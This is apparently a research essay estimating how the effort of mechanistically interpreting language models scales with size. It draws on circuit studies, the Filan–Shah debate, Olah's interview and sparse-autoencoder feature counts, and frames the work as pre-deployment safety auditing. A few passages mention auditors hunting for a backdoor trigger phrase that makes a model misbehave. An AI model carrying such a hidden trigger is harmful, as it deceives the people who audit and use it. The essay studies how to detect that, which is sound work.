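### Separating one-time costs from repeated costs

Some of the 39 person-months went on things that nobody has to pay for twice. Inventing path patching is a fixed cost, paid once however many circuits researchers go on to study. Running it on a new behavior is a marginal cost, paid again each time. Only the marginal part should grow with the scaling variable:

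effort on the large model = fixed cost + marginal cost × (ratio of scaling variables)^(effort exponent)

If 14 of 29 person-months were fixed and the ratio were 1,000 with an exponent of 1, the correct total would be about 15,000 person-months. Multiplying all 29 by 1,000 would give 29,000.

The companion post describes more effort of this kind. The team first replaced heads with their average output on ordinary task sentences. Removing the heads that detect a repeated name this way seemed to have little effect, because the averages still carried the information that some name was repeated. They switched to averages from sentences with three different names, and others can now avoid the mistake by reading about it. The sparse autoencoder work followed a similar course. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* tested the method on the second layer of a two-layer model, and *Attention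 SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* extended it to all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. The survey of heads came after both.

If someone has counted the work of inventing methods as recurring, later studies should take less effort because they reuse earlier methods. The inferred figures fit this pattern, at 15 person-months for the indirect-object circuit and 5 for the greater-than circuit. But they are weak evidence because the second circuit was also smaller. The effort per component was 0.58 person-months for the first and 0.45 for the second, so most of the drop may come from size.

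Repeating an old study would not measure the marginal effort either, because an AI agent that finds a known circuit quickly may be reproducing it from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes GPT-5 describing the name-mover heads of the indirect-object circuit correctly, though it gets the S-inhibition heads partly wrong and credits the work to Anthropic. A fair test would use existing tools to study a behavior that nobody has written about.

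Some findings do transfer with little extra work. McDougall and colleagues reran one of their weight tests on every head of GPT-2 medium, and the two heads that stood out were among the three that most oppose the right name in the indirect-object task. But they say they have no mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in larger models. A large enough jump in size may also mean repeating the fixed work of developing tools, as Anthropic's team built new ones to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

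### Why the studied behaviors are easier than average

Researchers chose these behaviors partly because they expected to succeed. *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object* calls its approach "streetlight interpretability" and says that it favors behaviors that are easy to interpret. The team picked indirect objects largely because the task is crisp and algorithmic, and they think it is probably unrepresentative. They suspect that most language-model behavior consists of many small heuristics spread across the network, which would be harder to trace.

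Researchers still use the same task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it again because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways and there is a literature to compare against. These are good reasons to choose it for an experiment, but they also mean that much of the record comes from one convenient example. Tools can reinforce this preference for convenient examples. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes a viewer that plots heads by various measures and recommends looking at the extremes, where heads are often doing something interpretable.

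Selection also happens within a task. Hanna and colleagues restricted their start years to the 12th through 18th centuries and dropped years that the model reads as one token. For the indirect-object task, ronakrm ran the model on all 9 million sentences that fit one family of the original templates, in *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*. The model failed for a noticeable fraction of the names, including "Lisa". Averaging over random sentences hides these failures, so the published circuit does not have to account for them.

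The survey of heads covered all 144, whether or not they looked promising, and found only 14 that looked as if they might have a single role. McDougall and colleagues spent an inferred nine person-months on a head with one main role on ordinary text. Because of this selection, nine person-months is probably too low for a typical head, which may need a separate explanation for each of its jobs. Including failed projects that never became papers would raise the average further, but nobody has counted them.

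### One record, two baselines

Suppose we estimate the effort needed to explain every attention head in GPT-2 small from three studies, on indirect objects, greater-than and copy suppression, which took 29 person-months in total. The studies involved at most 33 different heads, or 23% of the model's 144. This counts the copy-suppression head only once, since it is also one of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit.

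The first person counts only marginal effort. They assume that with path patching available, each study would take the five months inferred for greater-than, for a total of 15 person-months. They also count a head as explained once a study has assigned it a role. Dividing 15 by 0.23 gives them a baseline of about 65 person-months, or 5.5 researcher-years.

The second person keeps all 29 person-months but assumes that each head does five unrelated jobs and that each study explained only one of them. (The survey supports at least two jobs for most heads, and five is an assumption.) This lowers coverage to 4.6% and raises the baseline to about 630 person-months, or 53 researcher-years.

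| | Each head counts as explained (23%) | One job in five explained (4.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost only: 15 person-months | 5.5 researcher-years | 27 researcher-years |
| All costs: 29 person-months | 10.5 researcher-years | 53 researcher-years |

The two baselines differ by a factor of almost ten, though both people read the papers correctly. Coverage accounts for a factor of five and fixed effort for a factor of about two. Assuming two jobs per head instead of five would reduce the overall difference to a factor of about four. Including the survey of heads would widen it again, because someone who accepted ten features as an explanation of a head could count all 144 heads as explained after 10 person-months, less than one researcher-year.

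With a 1,000-fold ratio and an exponent of 1, the two baselines become 5,500 and 53,000 researcher-years. Both figures cover only the attention heads. The MLPs hold two-thirds of the weights in GPT-2 small's layers, and only the greater-than study, out of the three, examined any of them closely.

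## Scaling with parameter count

Counting parameters requires almost no judgment, whereas estimating a baseline for GPT-2 small requires deciding how many functions an attention head has and when someone has explained one. A network's developer fixes the parameter count before training, but the researcher chooses the number of features in a dictionary, and the number of behaviors depends on how someone divides them up. People who prefer parameters as the scaling variable also argue that any weight could matter. Training adjusts every weight, so an auditor who wants to rule out a dangerous computation can't ignore a block of weights just because nobody knows what it does.

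Larger networks also have larger components. Each neuron in GPT-2 small reads 768 numbers from the residual stream and writes to the same 768, so it has 1,536 weights. In the earlier example, with 1,000 times as many parameters and 71 times as many neurons, each neuron would have about 21,700 weights, or 14 times as many. Scaling by neurons assumes that each larger neuron takes no longer to explain than one in GPT-2 small, while scaling by parameters assumes that it takes 14 times as long.

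### Filan and Shah on the cost of understanding

Perhaps the most explicit argument for parameters comes from a 2020 comment thread on "An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment", a post by the alignment researcher Daniel Filan. Filan proposed that developers examine a trained system's internal structure before deployment to determine whether it could cause human extinction and might try to. For this, the system would need a property he called mechanistic transparency. This is close to a whole-model explanation, but no one person would have to understand everything. Instead, a developer's staff would together understand the intermediate-sized parts almost completely and know how they combine.

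The main critic in the thread was Rohin Shah, who repeated his objections in his weekly Alignment Newsletter and linked to the comment. Shah agreed that analyzing neural networks was useful, but he doubted that developers would ever understand a powerful one well enough to detect danger this way, because understanding it would take far more resources than training it.

Shah thought the work would grow linearly with the system's complexity in the best case, where the network is modular. If each module exchanges information with only a few others, a network with 1,000 modules has ten times as many modules and connections to explain as one with 100. If every module interacts with every other, the number of pairs rises about 100-fold, from 4,950 to 499,500. The effort exponent is 1 in the first case and approaches 2 in the second, if the interactions take up most of the work.

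He thought superlinear growth was more likely, mainly because he doubted that people would easily find modules they could understand, even in a network that has them. He also expected superhuman systems to use concepts that people lack. Any simplified description of a module leaves something out, so a researcher who builds one description on top of another could miss a problem in the omitted details. He thought unfamiliar inputs would be harder to work with than images, and that systems would become superhuman sooner in areas where people have no natural intuition, such as DNA and protein folding.

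Filan was already researching how to make networks modular and thought the best case was worth aiming for. He conceded that superhuman concepts would probably make the work harder. For incomplete descriptions, he proposed retraining each module to fit its description better, hoping that any remaining errors would reduce performance without causing a catastrophe. Shah guessed that this would not work very well, because good, complete descriptions may not exist. Another commenter quoted Wei Dai's prediction that a human-level system trained only for capability would have too many interacting modules for any team to understand. Filan thought that training might be able to favor simpler networks, and that hardly anyone had tried this.

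Nobody in the thread proposed a value for the exponent relating effort to parameter count, and "superlinear" could mean any exponent above 1. For a model 1,000 times as large, an exponent of 1.1 doubles the linear estimate, while an exponent of 2 multiplies it by 1,000.

### Ten person-years against fifty dollars

Shah first claimed that even if Filan's modularity research worked perfectly, an AI system that people understood would cost 100 times as much as one they did not. Filan agreed that such a system would probably be somewhat too expensive, but he thought the estimate was too high if it was based on OpenAI's work on image recognition, because later researchers would know what to look for. Shah replied that he had made the number up, and that an estimate based on existing work would be far higher.

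He then made that estimate. Training a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images, cost about $50. Researchers had probably spent around 10 person-years on understanding one such classifier. At $250,000 per person-year, that comes to $2.5 million:

$2,500,000 ÷ $50 = 50,000

Shah gave several reasons this ratio might be too high. Including researchers' time in the cost of training would lower it by a factor of at most 2, because he expected computing to cost more than researchers before long. Including the search for good training settings would also lower it by a factor of at most 2. The cost of collecting data seemed more important, and he tentatively suggested a factor of 10. He didn't adjust for less efficient training programs, which would cost more than $50, because developers who spend $100 million on a training run would already have made theirs efficient. Together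 these corrections divide the ratio by at most 40, which leaves at least 1,250, more than 12 times the figure he had made up.

Shah's figure of 10 person-years is a weak baseline. He phrased it as a question and didn't list the projects behind it. He described the researchers as perhaps getting close to a "mechanistic-ish" understanding, so the explanation was still incomplete, which biases the figure downward. He also expected future efforts to take less work because of the lessons learned, so part of the 10 person-years was a one-time effort, which biases the figure upward. The thread doesn't show which error is larger.

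### Parameters or neurons

Filan had described how the work grows in terms of neurons. Shah wrote that he would by default estimate difficulty from the number of parameters, and he asked whether a neuron with a much larger input wouldn't be harder to understand. He offered no measurement, and either answer is plausible. A neuron that responds to one simple property might be as easy to describe with 21,700 weights as with 1,536, but one that mixes many meanings would probably have room for more of them in a wider network.

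As with parameters and layers, the same growth in effort can have one exponent for parameters and another for neurons. If a network gets wider but not deeper, effort proportional to parameters grows with the square of the number of neurons, so readers can't tell whether two "linear" or "quadratic" estimates disagree unless they know which variable each one uses.

### How fast training costs grow

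Shah's original argument was that linear growth might keep the cost of understanding at a constant multiple of the cost of training. Filan objected that training costs probably grow faster than linearly too, because a larger network needs more training steps as well as more computation per step. He supported this with the scaling laws for language models that OpenAI researchers had published in 2020, which relate a model's loss to its size and training budget. In Filan's reading, the loss falls as the cost C to the power −0.05 when only cost limits the model, and as the number of parameters N to the power −0.08 when only size does. Setting the two equal gives

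C^0.05 ∝ N^0.08, so C ∝ N^(0.08 ÷ 0.05) = N^1.6

Filan said it was not at all obvious to him that the two could be equated. Shah called the result a pretty reasonable estimate. He accepted that the effort needed to understand a model might then grow more slowly than the compute used, but doubted that it would, for the reasons he had already given.

The exponent of 1.6 applies when the amount of training text grows as N^0.6, because the computation needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N, multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model 1,000 times as large would train on about 63 times as much text. This fits the advice of the time, reported in another issue of the Alignment Newsletter, to train very large models and stop before they had finished improving.

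In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, usually called the Chinchilla paper. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and concluded that training text should grow in proportion to parameter count. A model 1,000 times as large should therefore train on 1,000 times as much text, which raises the exponent to about 2.

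The effect on Shah's ratio is easy to calculate:

ratio for the large model = 50,000 × (parameter ratio)^(effort exponent − training exponent)

For a network 1,000 times the size of the image classifier, training would cost about $3.2 million with an exponent of 1.6 and $50 million with an exponent of 2. (This applies a rule for language models to an image classifier, as Filan and Shah did.)

| Effort exponent | Cost of understanding | Ratio if training grows as N^1.6 | Ratio if training grows as N^2 |
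|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.5 billion | 790 | 50 |
| 1.5 | $79 billion | 25,000 | 1,600 |
| 2 | $2.5 trillion | 790,000 | 50,000 |

The Chinchilla exponent helps Filan's argument. In 2020 the ratio would have risen with size if the effort exponent was above 1.6. Now it rises only if the exponent is above 2, the value for a network in which every pair of parts interacts. With linear growth the ratio falls to 50, half the figure that both men considered too expensive, and dividing by 40 for Shah's corrections brings it to slightly more than 1.

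But the ratio of understanding cost to training cost falls only because training becomes more expensive. Understanding costs the same in both columns and takes the same time, 10,000 researcher-years if effort grows linearly. With exponents of 1 for effort and 2 for training, training doesn't cost as much as understanding until the parameter ratio reaches 50,000, when each would cost $125 billion. Cheaper computing would raise the cost ratio, because it would lower the cost of training but not researchers' pay. The training exponent matters to a developer deciding whether understanding a model is affordable, but it doesn't help in choosing the effort exponent.

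### Olah's 50,000 parameters

Chris Olah, whose team had done the image-classifier work, discussed the same gap in a 2021 80,000 Hours interview with Robert Wiblin, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He said that the largest circuit his field had understood really carefully had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. A model with 100 billion parameters is 2 million times as large as that circuit, and even GPT-2 small is about 2,500 times as large.

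Olah called this the main downside of studying circuits but was optimistic about overcoming it. He thought continuing in the same way was more plausible than people might expect, though it wasn't what he would bet most on. One reason was that stronger models often seem to have crisper features that are easier to understand. His most rigorous evidence was a paper by Jacob Hilton in which features became more interpretable as the training data became more diverse. That experiment varied the data, not the parameter count, so it supports the idea only indirectly.

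The other reason was recurring patterns, which Olah calls motifs, an idea he borrowed from biologists who study networks inside cells. In a union, for example, one neuron combines two cases. Recognizing unions saves little work, but recognizing another motif, equivariance, saves a great deal. An image model may have many copies of one feature, each rotated to a different angle, and the copies in one layer connect to the copies in the next in the same way. A researcher who understands one set of connections understands them all. In the work on circuits that detect curves, this made the problem 50 times simpler.

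Savings of 50-fold would have to compound almost four times to close a gap of 2 million. They also affect an extrapolation less than they seem to, because the saving may already be part of the baseline. If people studied a small circuit with 50-fold repetition, the hours they recorded were already low. Suppose that k is the number of times an average parameter's pattern repeats. The ratio that matters is then

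(parameters ÷ k in the large model) ÷ (parameters ÷ k in the small model)

If k is 50 in both models, it cancels out and the effort still grows in proportion to parameters. If k is 50 in the small model and 500 in the large one, a 1,000-fold ratio falls to 100-fold. So motifs lower the effort exponent only if they repeat more in larger models. This is plausible, since a larger model has room for more features in each family, but the result for curves comes from one kind of circuit and doesn't show that this happens. Rotation is also a natural symmetry of images, and text has no close equivalent.

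Olah's second answer was to use more people. He thought it was not entirely crazy to have 1,000 people systematically audit a network that society depends on, and compared this to the number who work on internet security. Wiblin asked why not 10,000 or 100,000. If effort grows as parameter count to the power of 1.5, the 1,000 people who could explain the example model in a decade under linear scaling would need about 316 years, and even 100,000 people would need more than three. Hiring can make up for a large baseline, but if the exponent is high, the work soon becomes too much for any workforce as models grow.

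His third answer was to study larger structures. Olah had seen clusters of neurons that do similar things and regions where the weights follow a systematic pattern, and he compared them to tissues made of cells. An auditor worried about manipulation could concentrate on the part of the model that handles social reasoning. If that part held 1% of the parameters (an invented figure), the work would shrink 100-fold.

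The auditor is then no longer explaining the whole model, so the estimate should use the size of the relevant part, which may grow faster or slower than the rest. Someone also has to establish that the other 99% isn't involved in manipulation. Olah hopes that detailed work on small circuits will make the large-scale map trustworthy enough for that. For enumerative safety, the map would have to be nearly perfect, since a dangerous computation could sit in a region labeled as fruit recognition. Olah also considered automating the analysis a good fallback, though he preferred that people understand the model themselves.

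### Parameters that may not need explaining

Experiments suggest that many parameters don't matter. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues removed the smallest weights from image classifiers over several rounds. After retraining, some of the pruned networks matched the original, though very heavily pruned ones did worse. Filan cited research showing that training can find good solutions even when restricted to a small random slice of the possible weight settings. Shah pointed out that this restriction doesn't produce a network with fewer neurons, so it doesn't give researchers less to interpret.

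As with repeated patterns, if researchers can remove 80% of the weights from both the small and the large model, the ratio of their sizes does not change. It falls only if researchers can remove a larger share from the large model. Parameter count could therefore overstate the work in every model and still be a good scaling variable.

The parameters' function could change the estimate more. Some parameters store facts, such as the capital of a country, and others carry out procedures that apply to many inputs, such as copying a name from earlier in the sentence. Once researchers know how a model stores capitals, they should need little thought to find the next hundred, but a new procedure may need its own study.

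Suppose that GPT-2 small's parameters are divided equally between facts and procedures, and that the facts took 1 of the 10 researcher-years and the procedures took 9. If 99% of the parameters in a model 1,000 times as large store facts, the facts take 1,980 researcher-years and the procedures 180. The total, 2,160, is about a fifth of the linear estimate and gives an effort exponent of 0.78. If 90% of the large model's parameters store procedures, the total is 16,400. These shares are all invented, but the example shows that the exponent can differ from 1 when the mix changes with size, even if the effort per parameter of each kind is constant.

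Facts are often hard to tell from procedures. The addition features in Anthropic's 18-layer model, such as the one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, amount to a memorized table inside a procedure. Auditors also can't skip the facts, because if someone has trained a model to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase, that phrase may look like any other memorized item.

### Total and active parameters

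Many recent models don't use all of their parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The total parameter count includes every expert, while the active count includes only those that process a given token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total and about 37 billion active. That is about 5,400 times as many as GPT-2 small by the total count and 300 times as many by the active count. With a baseline of 10 researcher-years and an exponent of 1, the estimated effort is 54,000 researcher-years using the total count and 3,000 using the active count.

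The total parameter count is the right one for explaining a whole model, because every expert presumably runs on some input and an auditor can't leave out the ones that rarely do. The active count describes only one token, not a whole prompt. In most of DeepSeek-V3's layers, the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token. If it picked them at random, a 100-token prompt would use about 96% of the experts in a layer. The true share is probably lower because similar tokens tend to share experts, but explaining a whole prompt may still involve far more than the 37 billion parameters active for each token.

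Mixture-of-experts models also raise Shah's ratio. Training compute depends mostly on the active parameters, since the others aren't used on a given token, while the effort needed to understand the model depends on the total. For DeepSeek-V3, the ratio would be about 18 times as high as for an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text, assuming effort grows in proportion to parameters.

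Designers divide part of the network into experts, but training decides what each expert does, and its role need not match a category that people recognize. The experts therefore may not provide the modularity that Filan wanted. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports no obvious pattern in which experts handled which topics in Mistral AI's mixture-of-experts model. If the same is true of larger models, the boundaries between experts won't help an auditor decide which parts to read first, and the auditor will also have to explain the router.

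## Scaling with the number of features

Features are harder to count than parameters but much easier to name, since nobody can say what a single weight in a language model means. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. One feature they found was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, including the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its maximum activity, the model started to describe itself as the bridge.

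If a full explanation of a model is a list of such descriptions, the effort is a simple product:

effort = number of features × effort per feature

The number of features is then the obvious scaling variable. It also suggests an answer to Shah's question about whether a neuron with more inputs is harder to understand, which is that it is harder only if it takes part in more features. Neurons are a poor substitute for features. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled from their smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They also had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predict the activity of each on new text from its explanation. The predictions were significantly better for the features.

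Both factors in the product turn out to be hard to pin down.

### The dictionaries of 2024

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of different sizes on the residual stream at Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer. Many of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did similar work at OpenAI on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens of text. Their autoencoder keeps only the k most active features on each token and sets the rest to zero. They reduced the number of dead features by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training dead features to model the remaining error.

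| Model | Features in the dictionary | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

OpenAI's dictionary was half the size of Anthropic's largest and had more working features. Each dictionary covers one layer.

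Neither team thought it had found all the features. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They thought the full set was probably orders of magnitude larger, even for the one layer they studied. They had no estimate of the total and didn't know how they would recognize a complete set.

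Gao and colleagues instead measured the gap in training compute. They ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real activations and estimated that a model with the resulting loss would have needed 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the usual measure, the share of performance recovered relative to setting the activations to zero. The difference between the two figures supports the skeptics' complaint in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* that percentages of recovered performance make explanations look better than they are.

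The largest figure in circulation comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. He also wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that count includes dead features, and the number of working ones was closer to 12 million. He gives no calculation for the billion, but a result in *Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a number of that size plausible.

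### Rare concepts and the length of the list

Templeton and colleagues took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appears in text similar to the training data. They then checked which concepts had features of their own. Common elements almost always had one and rare elements usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature was close to the same simple expression for all three dictionaries:

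threshold frequency ≈ 1 ÷ number of alive features

The measured threshold was consistently a little below this value. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion alive features to have a dedicated feature for something that appears once in a billion tokens.

The rule also suggests that the list has no natural end. Many things follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If concepts do too, which Templeton and colleagues raise only as speculation, lowering the frequency cutoff tenfold gives about ten times as many concepts. The number of features to count then depends on how rare a concept can be before the researcher stops caring about it.

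This is awkward for extrapolation, which needs a ratio between two models. A researcher who wants every concept that appears at least once in a million tokens would list roughly a million features for any model that represents them all. The ratio of feature counts between a frontier model and GPT-2 small would then be 1, except for any concepts GPT-2 small never learned.

We could instead let the cutoff vary by model, by assuming that each model learns any concept that appears at least some fixed number of times in its training text. Templeton and colleagues make this assumption about autoencoders, not about language models. Training on 1,000 times as much text would then add concepts up to 1,000 times as rare, and under Zipf's law the list of learned concepts would be about 1,000 times as long. Under the Chinchilla rule, training text grows in proportion to parameters, so features and parameters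 would give the same estimate. In Filan's reading of the 2020 scaling laws, where training compute grows as N^1.6, a model 1,000 times as large gets only about 63 times as much text, so it would have about 63 times as many features.

A model may also not need a dedicated feature for every concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for places in New York state would together identify New York City. If models do this often, there are fewer features than concepts, but anyone interpreting the features has to work out the combinations.

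Rare features, such as one for a secret trigger phrase that an auditor is looking for, are also hard to study once a dictionary contains them. A feature for a concept that appears once per billion tokens has only about a 1% chance of being active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the standard test would nearly always classify it as dead. Labeling the feature requires text that activates it. Anthropic drew its examples from a dataset of 100 million tokens, according to *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), and a dataset of that size would contain the concept 0.1 times on average. Collecting 20 examples would mean running the model on about 20 billion tokens.

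### The compute a complete dictionary would take

A sparse autoencoder has two weight matrices, one for reading activations and one for reconstructing them. Each has one entry for every pairing of a feature with a dimension of the residual stream:

weights ≈ 2 × width × number of features

A dictionary of 131,072 features for one layer of GPT-2 small, which is 768 dimensions wide, has 201 million weights, more than the 124 million in the whole model. The example model with 124 billion parameters has a width of about 10,900, so a billion-feature dictionary for one of its 60 layers would have about 22 trillion weights, roughly 175 times as many as the model.

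Training compute grows with the number of features times the number of training tokens. If the autoencoder must see each feature a fixed number of times, tokens grow in proportion to features and compute grows with the square. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth. The number of tokens their autoencoders needed before they stopped improving grew as n^0.65 for GPT-4 and n^0.6 for GPT-2 small, where n is the number of features, so compute would grow as about n^1.6 to n^1.65. They expected this trend to break eventually, since each feature would have fewer tokens to learn from as n increased.

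Going from 16 million features to a billion, a 62-fold increase, would multiply the compute for a single layer by about 900 on the measured trend and by about 3,900 on the quadratic one. Templeton and colleagues concluded that finding all the features in all the layers of a model would take much more compute than training the model did, and that the field needs far more efficient algorithms. Both teams suggested a mixture-of-experts design for the autoencoder, so that each token uses only part of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues also hoped to learn rare features from less data.

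The estimate should also include engineers' time. Researchers have to shuffle the activations before training on them, and the activations for Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model took up 100 terabytes. In the team's early method, every job read the whole dataset. This eventually took days, so the team rewrote the method to work in several passes. In June 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 members, was trying to hire at least five more senior engineers, and expected engineering to be one of its main bottlenecks. Much of this work only has to be done once, because a better shuffling program works for any model, but each big increase in dictionary size has so far required more rewriting.

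### Whether the count is a fact about the model

A single San Francisco feature in Anthropic's smallest dictionary became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest, a pattern called feature splitting. The number of alive features grew about twelvefold between the smallest dictionary and the largest, so splitting alone nearly matched the overall growth rate for this feature. The two larger dictionaries also had new features, including a group about earthquakes that had no counterpart near the San Francisco feature in the smallest one.

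Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, separated the two kinds of growth by inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others could only replace features it already had. Leask then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. This often broke them down into combinations resembling the features of a smaller dictionary, so the features in large dictionaries often aren't basic units. Leask recommends choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

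That is sensible advice for steering a model, but it doesn't help estimate effort. Eleven San Francisco features count as eleven units of work, though someone who has understood one probably needs little time for the other ten.

Some properties may not fit the dictionary's format. An autoencoder represents each feature as one direction, but a model might represent a location on a map, for example, as a point on a surface with two or more dimensions. Researchers call such multidimensional features manifolds. An autoencoder could cover a manifold with many separate directions, each accurate for a small patch. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) adapts a mathematical model of how a network divides its limited capacity among features. In the adapted model, manifolds can take up so much of the dictionary that the autoencoder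 learns far fewer features than it has entries. Michaud and colleagues discuss only tentatively whether this happens in real autoencoders. If it does, the 12 million alive features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would overstate how many distinct things that dictionary found, even though it missed many boroughs.

Lower reconstruction error can't settle the right size either. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation its own entry, and it would explain nothing. For realistic sizes they fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results. With 32 active features per token, it works out to

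error ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 × n^(−0.16)

where an error of 1 is what you get by always guessing the average activation. The formula gives 0.30 for 16 million features and 0.25 for a billion, though a billion is far outside the range they tested. The remaining 0.20 doesn't shrink however large the dictionary gets. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may come from noise, or from structure of another kind that a sparse autoencoder doesn't capture.

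The ratio used in the extrapolation depends on dictionary sizes that researchers choose. Dividing the 16 million features in GPT-4's dictionary by the 131,072 in a dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 small gives 122. With a larger budget, someone could train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-2 small, and the ratio would be 1.

It is fairer to compare the dictionary sizes that reach the same error on each model. Gao and colleagues did this across a family of models built like GPT-4 and found that larger models need more features, and that each increase in dictionary size reduces their error less. This is the best evidence that the feature count rises with model size for a fixed error. But the count depends heavily on the error chosen, because halving the part of the error that more features can remove takes about 70 times as many features.

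### A ceiling from the number of parameters

Theoretical limits on the number of features a network can compute don't depend on the choice of dictionary. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved what they describe as the first lower bounds on the number of neurons and parameters a network needs to compute a given number of features in superposition. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), a later study of the same problem in toy networks, Adler and Shavit found an exponential gap between the number of features that a layer's activations can store and the number of computations that a network of the same size can perform. The number of features is therefore limited in practice by how many the network's weights can compute, and hardly at all by the width of the residual stream.

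A counting argument shows how such a limit arises. Suppose that a network has N input features and N output features, and that each output copies a different input, in an order with no pattern. There are N! possible orders, so the weights have to store enough information to identify one of them:

bits needed = log₂(N!) ≈ N × (log₂N − 1.44)

If each weight holds 16 bits, GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters hold about 2 billion bits, enough for 80 million features of this kind. A model with 1,000 times as many parameters could compute about 58 billion, or 720 times as many. This ceiling grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.95, and nearly with the square of the network's width, so extrapolating from the number of neurons would badly understate it.

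By this calculation, Amodei's billion features are too many for GPT-2 small but possible for a model with at least 2 billion parameters. The calculation gives only an upper limit on the number of features, and nobody knows how close real models come to it. The limit also applies only to features connected without a pattern. A network can use a short rule to produce a feature for every pairing of a city with a language, so millions of features might require very few bits. Olah hopes people can understand such families of features together. The irregular features use up the network's capacity, and people probably have to read them individually.

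### The price of a billion labels

In July 2024, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published a pipeline that uses language models to label features and reported its cost. A language model is given passages in which a feature is active, with the activating words marked, and writes an explanation. In a test that EleutherAI calls detection, another model is given the explanation and a mixture of passages and must identify which ones activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, the model must judge whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.

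EleutherAI estimated the cost for 1.5 million GPT-2 features, roughly the total from a 131,072-feature dictionary for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. The billion-feature figures below scale each price linearly with the number of features. The last row assumes five minutes per feature and Shah's $250,000 per person-year.

| Labeled by | 1.5 million features | 1 billion features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | $0.9 million |
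| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | $5.7 million |
| Earlier automated methods | about $200,000 | $133 million |
| People | 62 researcher-years, $16 million | 42,000 researcher-years, $10 billion |

Most of the saving over the earlier methods came from cheaper checking of explanations. Those methods used a model to predict the feature's activity on every token, which took about 24,000 prompt tokens to check five passages, while detection takes fewer than 800. In EleutherAI's price table, writing a million explanations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3,400, detection cost $2,540 and the older check cost $96,000.

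The low prices also include little checking. The $8,500 is close to what the price table gives for one explanation and one check on five passages per feature. In its experiments, EleutherAI tested each explanation on 70 passages, which takes 14 such checks. Doing that for a billion features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would raise the bill from about $6 million to about $39 million at the same prices. Even so, labeling a billion features would cost a small fraction of what a human workforce would. In the example of the 124-billion-parameter model, training the dictionary would cost far more than labeling it.

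EleutherAI found that a substantial share of features in GPT-2's early layers respond to particular words regardless of context. These features need hardly any work, because a simple program can identify them before a language model reads anything. The effort per feature therefore varies by layer, and using GPT-2's average could mislead. EleutherAI's explanations also scored worse on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, perhaps because its features need more complicated explanations or because its dictionary was smaller relative to the model.

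### What a label leaves out

An explanation can match every example its author saw and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues give the case of a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" covers all of these examples, and an older scoring method rated it highly because that method barely penalized overly broad explanations. They expect this failure to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. Random passages are a weak test of a narrow feature because almost none contain text similar to what activates it.

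EleutherAI tried a harder test on 300 explanations, asking a model to write new sentences that would activate the feature. For a significant fraction of the explanations, none of the sentences did. The model writing the sentences may be at fault, but the explanation could equally be missing context the feature depends on. Fuzzing also had problems, as the model almost never noticed when the wrong words were marked, even though the researchers had picked them at random.

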